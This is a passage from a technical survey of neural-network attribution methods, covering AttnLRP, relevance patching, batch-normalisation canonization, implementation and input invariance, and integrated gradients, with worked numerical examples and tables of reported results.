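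Achtibat and colleagues derive all these rules within deep Taylor decomposition, but make different choices for different layers. For the softmax, they expand around the actual input and keep the constant term. For products, they also expand around the actual input, but either drop the constant term or spread it evenly. For normalisation, they expand around zero. They treat the layers differently because products and RMSNorm return zero at a zero input, while the softmax does not. This is a sensible guide, but Sixt and Landgraf had shown that the choice of root points leaves a lot of freedom, so the derivations alone only weakly support the rules.

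### Running the rules in one backward pass

Achtibat and colleagues write their general rule in a form that suits automatic differentiation. For a layer $f$ with input $x$ and matrix of derivatives $J$, the relevance of the input is

$$R(x) = x \odot J^\top \big(R(f) \oslash (f(x) + \varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\odot$ and $\oslash$ multiply and divide element by element. The middle step is ordinary backpropagation, so a program needs only a few extra element-wise operations per layer. The rules that hold something constant are even simpler, because libraries such as PyTorch have a command that stops the gradient at a chosen quantity.

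For language models, every AttnLRP relevance has the form $x_i D_i$, where $D_i$ is a modified derivative of the output, if one ignores the small stabilisers. The following coefficients replace the ordinary derivatives in the chain rule:

| Operation | Coefficient in AttnLRP | Relation to the ordinary derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | the weight | equal |
| Softmax | the softmax derivative | equal |
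| Activation function $f(z)$ | $f(z)/z$ | equal for ReLU, different for smoother functions |
| Product $ab$ | $b/2$ for $a$, $a/2$ for $b$ | half |
| Normalisation | $1/g$ | omits the change in $g$ |

If every row were marked "equal", the method would be gradient × input, and equivalent networks would get the same attributions. Attributions can therefore depend on implementation only because of the rules in the last three rows. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens, are a separate case because AttnLRP uses the γ-rule in many of their linear layers.

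### The 2024 tests of AttnLRP

To test how well the attributions reflect a model's behaviour, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens from highest-rated to lowest, recorded how the output fell, and repeated this in reverse order. The score is the area between the two resulting curves. They tested ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, and LLaMa 2-7b, a Meta language model that either classified film reviews or predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles.

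For two other language models, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, they used SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset in which annotators marked the answer within a passage. The last two columns give the fraction of correctly answered questions for which the highest-rated token lay inside the marked answer.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2, reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5, SQuAD |
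|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

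AttnLRP has the best or joint best score in every column. On the vision transformer, however, most of the improvement over CP-LRP came from the γ-rule, which raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, while the new attention rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues suggest bypassing the softmax in vision models when speed matters.

The new rules made the largest difference on Mixtral, where accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.96 (46 percentage points, which the paper reports as 46%). Mixtral has an additional softmax that routes each token to a few of its sub-networks, and its feed-forward layers contain gates, so CP-LRP's shortcuts could cause errors in more places.

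The comparison is less one-sided than it looks in the table. Integrated gradients used 20 steps, the fewest that Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended, and the table doesn't show whether more would have helped. On a second SQuAD measure, which compared all the positively rated tokens with the marked answer, AttnLRP scored lower on Mixtral (0.72) than AtMan (0.83), a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time.

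Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether relevance scores identify hidden units that affect the output. Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and AttnLRP gave high relevance to a unit in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold. When the researchers switched that unit off and strongly amplified a unit in layer 18 linked to sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that the two units influence the output, but one edited prompt is little evidence of how reliably the method finds such units.

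### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers assigned no relevance to this information. In the simplest design, a model learns one vector per position and adds it to the token's own vector. The position vector doesn't depend on the token, so it acts like a bias. If a component is the sum of 3 from the token and 1 from the position, and its relevance is 4, the ε-rule gives 3 to the token and 1 to the position. Leaving out the position's share breaks conservation, so Bakish and colleagues add it to the relevance of the token at that position.

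Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by angles that depend on position. Treating the rotation as a fixed linear layer passes all the relevance through to the query and key. Bakish and colleagues instead treat it as an additional input in each layer, so a query or key becomes a product of two inputs, and they give the rotation half of the relevance. They call the result "an equivalent forward path" because the model's outputs stay the same. The tokens' attributions still change, so this is a deliberate use of implementation dependence. A token's final score adds up only the positive parts, so the final scores need not sum to the output even though the layer rules conserve relevance.

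Bakish and colleagues report that their method clearly outperforms AttnLRP on text and images, including with LLaMA 3. Those results support giving relevance to positions, but they don't show that half is the right share.

### Relevance patching

The same backward coefficients have found a use in the search for circuits, the small sets of components inside a model that produce a particular behaviour. The standard method, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt but overwrites the activation of one component with its value from a second prompt. The resulting change in the output measures the component's effect. Since every component needs its own run, researchers often use a cheaper estimate, attribution patching, which multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient:

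$$\hat c(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x_{\text{original}}} .$$

Here $n$ is the component's activation and $L$ is a measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores of two possible answers. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduce relevance patching, which keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with LRP coefficients.

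Their main test uses sentences such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". In the second prompt the two names trade places. Over 100 such pairs, they measured the correlation between each estimate and the true effects from activation patching. They did this separately for attention outputs, for the outputs of the feed-forward layers (MLPs), and for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Five of the eight models show the range of results, rounded to two decimals, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

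| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Across the eight models, relevance patching did worse only on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. The correlations are much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, and it is unclear from these data whether size or architecture is responsible.

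On the GPT-2 and Pythia models, relevance patching achieves these gains with only two changes to attribution patching. It holds the normalisation scale constant and uses $f(z)/z$ as the slope of each activation function. For Qwen2 and Gemma2, it also halves the gradient at gates. Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so the results are evidence for the normalisation and activation rules but not for AttnLRP's way of dividing attention products.

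There is also a mismatch in the formula. The slope $f(z)/z$ covers the step from zero to the original value, but the formula multiplies it by the change between two prompts. Take GELU, the smooth activation function in GPT-2, and let its input go from 2 to −2:

| Estimate | Predicted change in output |
|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative at 2 | −4.34 |
| LRP slope $f(z)/z$ at 2 | −3.91 |
| Rescale slope between 2 and −2 | −2.00 |
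| True change | −2.00 |

DeepLIFT's slope is exact for a single unit, and both forward passes it needs are already available. In a deep network it would be approximate too, because patching one component moves later units only part of the way to their values on the second prompt. Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching with attribution patching and integrated gradients but not with DeepLIFT, so their results don't show whether Rescale would do better.

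Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as more interpretable units. They selected circuits using 300 examples, replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations, and measured how much of the model's performance remained on 100 new examples. Circuits found by relevance patching preserved about as much performance as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps. Around 100 features accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 ordinary neurons were needed to account for half.

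The experiments reported by Achtibat and colleagues and by Jafari and colleagues keep the program fixed and vary the attribution method, so they don't directly test implementation dependence. A direct test would compare attributions for two programs with identical outputs. Activation patching can't provide a neutral standard for that comparison, because it measures the effects of hidden components, and an equivalent network may not contain the same ones.

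The rules also vary between studies. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses relevance patching with the halved gradient at gates and a constant normalisation scale, as Jafari and colleagues did, but it also holds the attention weights constant. A component whose only effect is to change where a later layer attends therefore gets a score of zero, though it can get a non-zero score in Jafari and colleagues' version.

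## Rewriting networks in practice, and whether invariance should be required

Engineers often rewrite a trained network without changing its outputs, for example to make it run faster. Many LRP users do so because they expect better heatmaps. These rewrites test implementation dependence more realistically than networks built as counterexamples. Some leave every attribution unchanged, while others cause a rule to attribute the output to a different input.

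### Which rewrites change which attributions

Two rewrites are possible in any ReLU network. The units of a layer can trade places, as long as their weights move with them, and one can multiply the weights and bias before a ReLU by a positive constant and divide the weights after it by the same constant. Neither affects the rules in the table, because the constant cancels in the backward pass. (The ε-rule is an exception unless ε is negligible.) The rules start to differ when a rewrite changes the number of linear steps:

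| Rewrite | LRP-0, bias counted | LRP-0, bias left out | z⁺- and γ-rules | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | same | same | same | same | same |
| Rescaling weights across a ReLU | same | same | same | same | same |
| Splitting or merging linear layers | same | can change | can change | same | can change |
| Folding in batch normalisation | same | can change | can change | same | can change |

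Merging replaces two successive linear layers with one, whose weight matrix is the product of the two originals. This doesn't affect Rescale or LRP-0 with the bias counted, because both use the ordinary weights at a linear layer and so multiply the same two matrices in the backward pass. Merging can change attributions under the z⁺- and γ-rules, which modify each matrix before using it, since the product of two modified matrices usually differs from the modified merged matrix. Rescale attributions change only if a rewrite alters the nonlinear units or their inputs, as in the networks $f$ and $g$.

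Inserting a step that does nothing can change RevealCancel's attributions. The rule separates the positive and negative terms of the weighted sum before a ReLU. If another linear step comes between that sum and the ReLU, the ReLU receives only one term, so there is nothing to separate and RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale. In the network for the minimum of two inputs, such a step changes the attributions at $(3, 1)$ from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0, 1)$.

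### Folding in batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is the most common reason to merge linear steps. During training it subtracts the mean of a unit's values over a batch of examples, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are fixed, so the step only multiplies and adds. With $w_{BN}$ and $b_{BN}$ for the learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ for a small stabiliser, a linear layer followed by batch normalisation computes

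$$s\,(w \cdot x + b - \mu) + b_{BN} = (s w)\cdot x + s(b - \mu) + b_{BN}, \qquad s = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} .$$

The right-hand side is a single linear layer with new weights and a new bias.

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a weighted sum, the normalisation step adds 2, and the result of 4 has a relevance of 4. If the step is separate, the z⁺-rule divides the relevance equally between the weighted sum of 2 and the added 2. The weighted sum's share of 2 all goes to the first input, because only that input's contribution is positive. If the step is folded into the weighted sum, the added 2 becomes a bias. The positive terms are then 3 and 2, so the first input gets three fifths of 4, which is 2.4.

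| Rule | Separate step | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, bias counted | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Rescale, zero reference | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| ε = 1 | 1.6, −0.53 | 2.4, −0.8 |
| γ = 1 | 2.4, −0.4 | 2.67, −0.44 |
| z⁺ | 2, 0 | 2.4, 0 |

These differences are modest, but a negative scale can reverse the explanation. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −4 to a weighted sum, and the normalisation step multiplies the resulting −3 by −1. The output is 3, and the second input is responsible for it. If the normalisation step is kept separate, the z⁺-rule passes the whole relevance of 3 through the weighted sum to the first input, because only that input raised the sum, even though raising the sum lowers the output. After folding, the contributions are −1 and 4, and the second input correctly gets the 3.

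*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposed folding each normalisation step into the nearest linear layer before running LRP. This is an example of **canonization**, which means replacing a network with an equivalent one that lacks the components for which the propagation rules work badly. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues extended canonization to more architectures in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022). The formula above is enough for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, because they normalise directly after a linear layer.

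Zero padding can prevent a normalisation from being folded into the convolutional layer that follows it. Suppose the normalisation adds 1 to every value in an image, the layer then pads the edges with zeros, and a filter sums three neighbouring values. The sum rises by 3 in the interior but by only 2 at an edge, where one of the three values is padding. The folded bias would therefore have to vary with position, which a standard convolutional layer doesn't allow.

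DenseNet, an image classifier in which each block receives the outputs of all earlier blocks, is harder still. It normalises first, then applies a ReLU, then a convolution. Pahde and colleagues swap the first two steps by using an activation function that returns a threshold $\theta$ instead of zero when the unit is off, and then fold the normalisation into the convolution. (For units with a negative scale, their printed formula compares the input with $-\theta$, where the equality requires $\theta$. This is presumably a misprint, since it would change the network's output.)

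Purely linear rewrites can't change LRP-0 attributions when the bias is counted, but the swap can. For example, if a normalisation step subtracts 1 from an input of 0.5 and passes the result to a ReLU, the unit outputs 0. If another unit contributes 3 to the next layer, the relevance of 3 splits into 0 and 3. After the swap, the first unit outputs its threshold of 1, and the next layer subtracts 1 as a bias. The contributions are then 1, 3 and −1, so LRP-0 gives the inactive unit a relevance of 1. LRP passes relevance through activation functions unchanged, so that 1 reaches an input whose gradient is zero. Rescale is not affected, because the swap doesn't change how the two steps together respond to a change in input.

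### How much canonization helps

Pahde and colleagues compared heatmaps before and after canonization on four pre-trained classifiers, using up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They tested three methods: Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to the z⁺-rule, and two preset combinations of LRP rules named α2β1 and ε+. They left out integrated gradients and other methods that depend only on the gradient, since canonization can't change their heatmaps.

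The table gives four of their six measures, before and after canonization. Faithfulness is the average fall in the class score as they blurred the highest-rated regions. Localisation is the share of relevance inside the box that annotators drew around the object. Sensitivity is how much the map changes under small changes to the image, and class overlap is how similar the map is to the one for a random other class. Lower values are better for the last two.

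| Network | Method | Faithfulness | Localisation | Sensitivity | Class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Excitation Backprop | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| | α2β1 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.59 → 0.66 |
| | ε+ | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | Excitation Backprop | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
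| | α2β1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| | ε+ | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Excitation Backprop | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| | α2β1 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
| | ε+ | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | Excitation Backprop | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.17 | 0.75 → 0.89 |
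| | α2β1 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| | ε+ | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Localisation improved in ten of the twelve cases and faithfulness in eight. The gains were large only for DenseNet, and faithfulness did not change on ResNet-18. Sensitivity improved in six cases and worsened in six, while class overlap improved in three and worsened in six.

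Pahde and colleagues attribute the rise in class overlap to the gain in localisation, since a map that concentrates on the object will look similar for every class. This is reasonable, but it also means that some of the gain comes from marking the object whichever class is being explained. The values near 1 for Excitation Backprop fit the finding of Sixt and colleagues that such maps hardly depend on the class.

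The clearest failure is α2β1 on EfficientNet-B0, where canonization reduced faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20. Pahde and colleagues infer that α2β1 is poorly suited to EfficientNets. But α2β1 was the most faithful of the three methods on that network before canonization, so the problem seems to be combining this rule with the folded form. Excitation Backprop also localised worse on the folded EfficientNet, an exception they don't mention in their text.

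A second experiment used a Relation Network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects from CLEVR-XAI, a dataset that records which objects each question depends on. For LRP with the z⁺-rule and a special first-layer rule, canonization raised localisation from 0.79 to 0.86 on complex questions and from 0.75 to 0.83 on simple ones. For Excitation Backprop, it lowered localisation from 0.82 to 0.77 on complex questions and from 0.76 to 0.70 on simple ones. Faithfulness never changed by more than 0.01. The two methods use nearly the same rule above the first layer, so the effect of canonization apparently depends on details that few users would check.

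Canonization also affects which constants work best in LRP rules. For VGG-13, Pahde and colleagues divided the layers into four groups and tried every combination of six values of γ per group, with and without canonization, for a total of $2 \cdot 6^4 = 2{,}592$ settings. Each measure favoured a different setting, though high values of γ in the first layers did well on faithfulness, localisation and complexity. The most faithful value of γ in those layers depended strongly on whether the network had been canonized, so LRP rules tuned for one form of a network may not suit another.

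They suggested evolutionary algorithms to make the search more efficient, and *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses such algorithms to tune LRP. Its printed rules omit the bias from every denominator, which also affects what folding does.

The original and folded networks give the same outputs, so the blurring test applies the same function to both sets of maps, and any difference in faithfulness comes from the maps alone. A test that uses only the network's outputs can therefore help to choose between forms of a network, but it can't show that the better-scoring form is the correct one.

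Pahde and colleagues write that canonization can overcome the lack of implementation invariance. It does so for batch normalisation. Merging every pair of adjacent linear layers would also repair $(x_1 + x_2) - x_2$, the network for which the z⁺-rule credited an irrelevant input. But if the inputs can't be negative, as with the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer, the network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

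also returns $x_1$, and the z⁺-rule gives the same wrong answer of $(0.5, 0.5)$ at $(1, 1)$. It contains no adjacent linear layers to merge. Nor do $f$ and $g$ contain any batch normalisation to fold, so canonization leaves them different.

### Equivalent forms of attention

Transformers normalise differently and multiply signals together, so folding batch normalisation doesn't help with them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* directly compares two equivalent softmax-free attention layers, one computing $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$. Networks using each layer, with the same weights, classified small handwritten digits with 85% accuracy.

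The correlation between the AttnLRP maps of the two networks was 0.79, while integrated gradients necessarily gave identical maps. The paper also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, the change in output from setting a single pixel to zero. The correlations with these scores were 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP and −0.37 for integrated gradients. The paper concludes that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient.

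That conclusion is right, but the figure of −0.37 is odd. If the queries, keys and values have no biases, every term of the output is a product involving three pixel values, so integrated gradients with a zero reference is exactly one third of gradient × input. Setting one pixel out of 196 to zero should usually change the output by roughly that pixel's gradient × input, so the correlation ought to be positive. The experimenters divided each map by its sum, which reverses the sign of any map whose sum is negative, and this may explain the negative figure.

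Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard. In a test with BERT, an older language model, experimenters removed words from long film reviews in order of their relevance scores. The gap between removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant first was 3.14 for leave-one-out and 6.36 for AttnLRP (larger is better). So leave-one-out, which had served as ground truth for judging AttnLRP, ranked words less well than AttnLRP did.

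The paper suggests canonizing whole attention blocks, by analogy with folding batch normalisation, but doesn't develop the idea. This would require a rule that treats the block as a single function of its inputs, which again raises the question of how to divide a product's relevance among its factors.

### Shifting the input

A related test changes the data as well as the network. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add the same constant vector $m$ to every input and correct the first layer's biases to cancel it:

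$$w\cdot(x + m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w \cdot x + b .$$

All the activations stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a method should give the same heatmap in both cases, a requirement they call input invariance.

A unit with weights 2 and 3 and no bias outputs 2 when its inputs are a bright pixel with value 1 and a dark pixel with value 0. Subtracting 1 from both pixels changes the bright one to 0 and the dark one to −1. The corrected bias is 5, so the output is still $-3 + 5 = 2$.

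| Method | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Pixels from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Gradient × input | 2, 0 | 0, −3 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Integrated gradients or Rescale, zero reference | 2, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Integrated gradients or Rescale, black reference | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

LRP-0 without the bias moves the whole credit from the bright pixel to the dark one, though its attributions still add up to 2.

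Kindermans and colleagues made the same shift on MNIST digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and 98.3% accuracy. The raw gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps before and after the shift, but the maps from gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero reference changed. Integrated gradients with a black reference gave the same maps, because the darkest pixel value shifts with the data. PatternAttribution did too, because it uses the covariance of the training data to estimate which direction in the input drives each unit, and adding a constant doesn't change a covariance.

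They then tried patterned shifts. Adding a checkerboard to the input made a checkerboard appear in the heatmaps of integrated gradients, even with the black reference, because that reference was still a uniform image. Next they worked out which shift would make gradient × input show a hand-drawn cat, and limited it to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared as the explanation of a digit under gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with either reference, and only PatternAttribution was unaffected.

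The test differs from implementation invariance, although both compare networks that behave alike. The original unit returns 0 for the input $(0, 0)$ and the shifted one returns 5, so they compute different functions. Gradient × input and integrated gradients satisfy implementation invariance, and both can fail here. (Kindermans and colleagues add that even the raw gradient would differ between networks with different weights and identical predictions. That is true of guided backpropagation but not of the gradient, which depends only on the function.)

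Integrated gradients and Rescale give the original attributions under any shift, including the cats, if $m$ is also added to the reference, because every activation is then the same as before on both the input and the reference. The failures came from keeping the old reference after the shift had changed its meaning. LRP has no explicit reference to shift, so its users have to choose the data encoding carefully.

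### Credit for a function or for a computation

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for implementation invariance because credit for an output should depend only on the function the network computes, and because chance may determine which of two equivalent sets of weights training produces.

The argument from training is weaker than it seems. Every ReLU network has equivalent copies, made by reordering units and rescaling weights, but the usual rules give them all the same attributions. Two training runs are very unlikely to end in, say, the forms $f$ and $g$, because separate runs normally produce functions that differ at least slightly. Equivalent networks more often differ in form because of an engineer's decisions, such as whether to fold batch normalisation before exporting a model.

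Such decisions give the axiom a better practical justification. Suppose a regulator asks a lender for heatmaps that show why its model rejected an applicant. If the heatmaps depend on the form of the network, the lender can choose a form that makes them look harmless, and comparing predictions will not reveal it. The linear layer inserted into VGG19 and the cat in the digits both show how much heatmaps can be manipulated. An invariant method prevents the first kind of manipulation but not the second.

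One can argue against requiring invariance on the grounds that the function is not all there is to explain. Pahde and colleagues describe LRP as explaining a prediction from a message-passing point of view, in which the predictor's structure affects the explanation by design. Someone who wants to know which parts of a network produced an output needs an explanation that depends on that structure. The axiom doesn't constrain attributions to hidden units, because an equivalent network may not contain them. The argument is less convincing for input features. In the batch normalisation example with the negative scale, the z⁺-rule followed the network's steps but credited the input that lowered the output.

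A stronger objection is that a good choice of form can improve an explanation. Consider the maximum of two positive inputs just on either side of a tie:

| Method | At $(1.01, 1)$ | At $(0.99, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, or integrated gradients from zero | 1.01, 0 | 0, 1 |
| z⁺-rule on $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.01, 1 | 0, 1 |
| z⁺-rule on the symmetric network | 0.51, 0.5 | 0.495, 0.505 |
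| Shapley value | 0.51, 0.5 | 0.495, 0.505 |

The symmetric network is

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The attributions in all four rows sum to the output. The gradient methods are implementation invariant but not continuous, because a tiny change in the input moves all the credit from one feature to the other. The z⁺-rule is continuous here but depends on the network. It gives exactly the Shapley values in one backward pass on the symmetric form, but credits almost everything to $x_2$ on the other form, even though the two inputs play the same role in a maximum.

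Shapley values are conservative, continuous and implementation-invariant in this example, so the three properties are compatible in principle, though they conflict for methods that need only a few passes through the network. Pahde and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Grégoire Montavon, one of LRP's developers, in which two implementations of the same function received very different relevance scores.

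Some researchers choose the form deliberately. Neuralization rewrites a model that isn't a neural network as one, in order to apply propagation rules to it. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) does this for support vector machines and for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new point by a majority vote of the $k$ closest training examples. The result of the vote is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is useless as an explanation. The equivalent network begins with linear units, one for each pair of training points from opposite classes:

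$$z_{ij} = (x - m_{ij})\cdot w_{ij} .$$

Further layers then select among these units. For $k = 1$, $m_{ij}$ can be the midpoint of the pair and $w_{ij}$ the positive point minus the negative one. Then $z_{ij}$ is half the difference between the squared distances to the two points, and it is positive when $x$ is closer to the positive one. If the positive point is $(4, 0)$, the negative one is $(0, 0)$, and the input is $(3, 1)$, the unit's value is $1 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 0 = 4$, so the first feature gets 4 and the second gets 0. This makes sense because moving the input in the second direction changes its squared distance to both points by the same amount.

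The network has the same decision boundary as the classifier, but it returns a margin, whereas the vote returns only a class. The two are therefore not functionally equivalent, and the axiom doesn't apply to them. The explanation is informative because of the margin, which the researchers chose. Using plain distances instead of squared ones would give the same boundary but a margin of about 1.75 (0.87 after halving) instead of 4. Anyone defending neuralization must therefore justify choosing one margin over the others.

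One compromise would be to convert all networks that compute the same function into a single standard network before applying LRP. If such a procedure existed, the attributions would satisfy implementation invariance under any LRP rule. For the maximum function, the symmetric network would be a good candidate for the standard form. Folding batch normalisation is a small step in this direction, but it leaves most equivalent networks distinct, and someone would still have to justify the standard form for each function.

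Implementation invariance also rules out very little by itself. A method that divides the change in output equally among all features depends only on the function and satisfies completeness, but it doesn't show which features contributed to the change.

### What integrated gradients offers instead

Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance without any canonization. Its most obvious drawback is the amount of computation it needs. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* says that LRP's main advantage for models with thousands of input features is that it needs only one forward and one backward pass, and DeepLIFT adds only a forward pass on the reference. Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at each of the 20 to 300 points that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The difference hardly matters for one image, but it does for a million DNA sequences with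 20 shuffled references each.

Its attributions also depend on the reference and the path, neither of which the function determines. The cat in the digits shows what a bad reference can do, and paths other than the straight line split the credit for $x_1^2 x_2$ differently.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight-line path in two steps. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity, which means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. They then claimed that integrated gradients, which uses the straight line, is the only path method that treats symmetric features alike. Lundstrom and colleagues disputed the first step because it relied on cost-sharing results from economics, which cover a different class of functions. Other researchers gave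 counterexamples to the second.

The first step can fail, as a modified version of integrated gradients for smooth functions shows. This version adds the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$ at the reference to the attribution of $x_1$ and subtracts it from that of $x_2$. It keeps the same total, is still linear, still gives zero to a feature that $f$ ignores, and depends only on the function. But for $f = x_1 x_2$, with reference $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, it gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ between these points never lowers the output, so no path along which both inputs rise can produce the −0.5.

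Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls on any path that moves each feature from its reference value to its actual one without reversing direction. This excludes the construction above and also RevealCancel, which gave one input of a minimum function a negative attribution. With the new axiom, the remaining methods are averages of path methods over such paths.

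Shapley values are among them, because they average over the paths that change one feature at a time. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* therefore uses further conditions to single out integrated gradients. One of its results shows that, among methods that use a single steady path, only integrated gradients treats symmetric features alike and gives the same attributions when a feature's units change, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other results drop the restriction to a single path and add different axioms.

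There is now a proof that integrated gradients is unique, but it relies on assumptions that a user may or may not want. Shapley values also satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and symmetry, but they average over many paths instead of using one, which takes more computation.

### Networks without biases

A designer who can still choose the network can avoid part of the dispute by leaving out all the biases. In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero reference equals gradient × input, so computing it takes one backward pass instead of hundreds. The Rescale rule with a zero reference and both versions of LRP-0 also give the same attributions. All of these methods satisfy both completeness and implementation invariance, which LRP-0 can't do when there are biases.

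Without biases, the network can't represent a threshold such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, or the functions $f$ and $g$. An all-zero image gets a score of zero for every class, and doubling the contrast of an image doubles all its scores without changing their order. Deleting the biases from a trained network changes the function it computes, so one has to train the network without them and also remove the constant term from batch normalisation.

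Zero must also be a sensible reference. With any other reference, integrated gradients needs its many steps again, and DeepLIFT can again depend on the form of the network. Some of the earlier problems also don't come from biases. A network can compute the maximum or minimum of two inputs without biases, so gradient × input still moves all the credit from one input to the other at a tie. The z⁺-rule still depends on how the network adds and subtracts.
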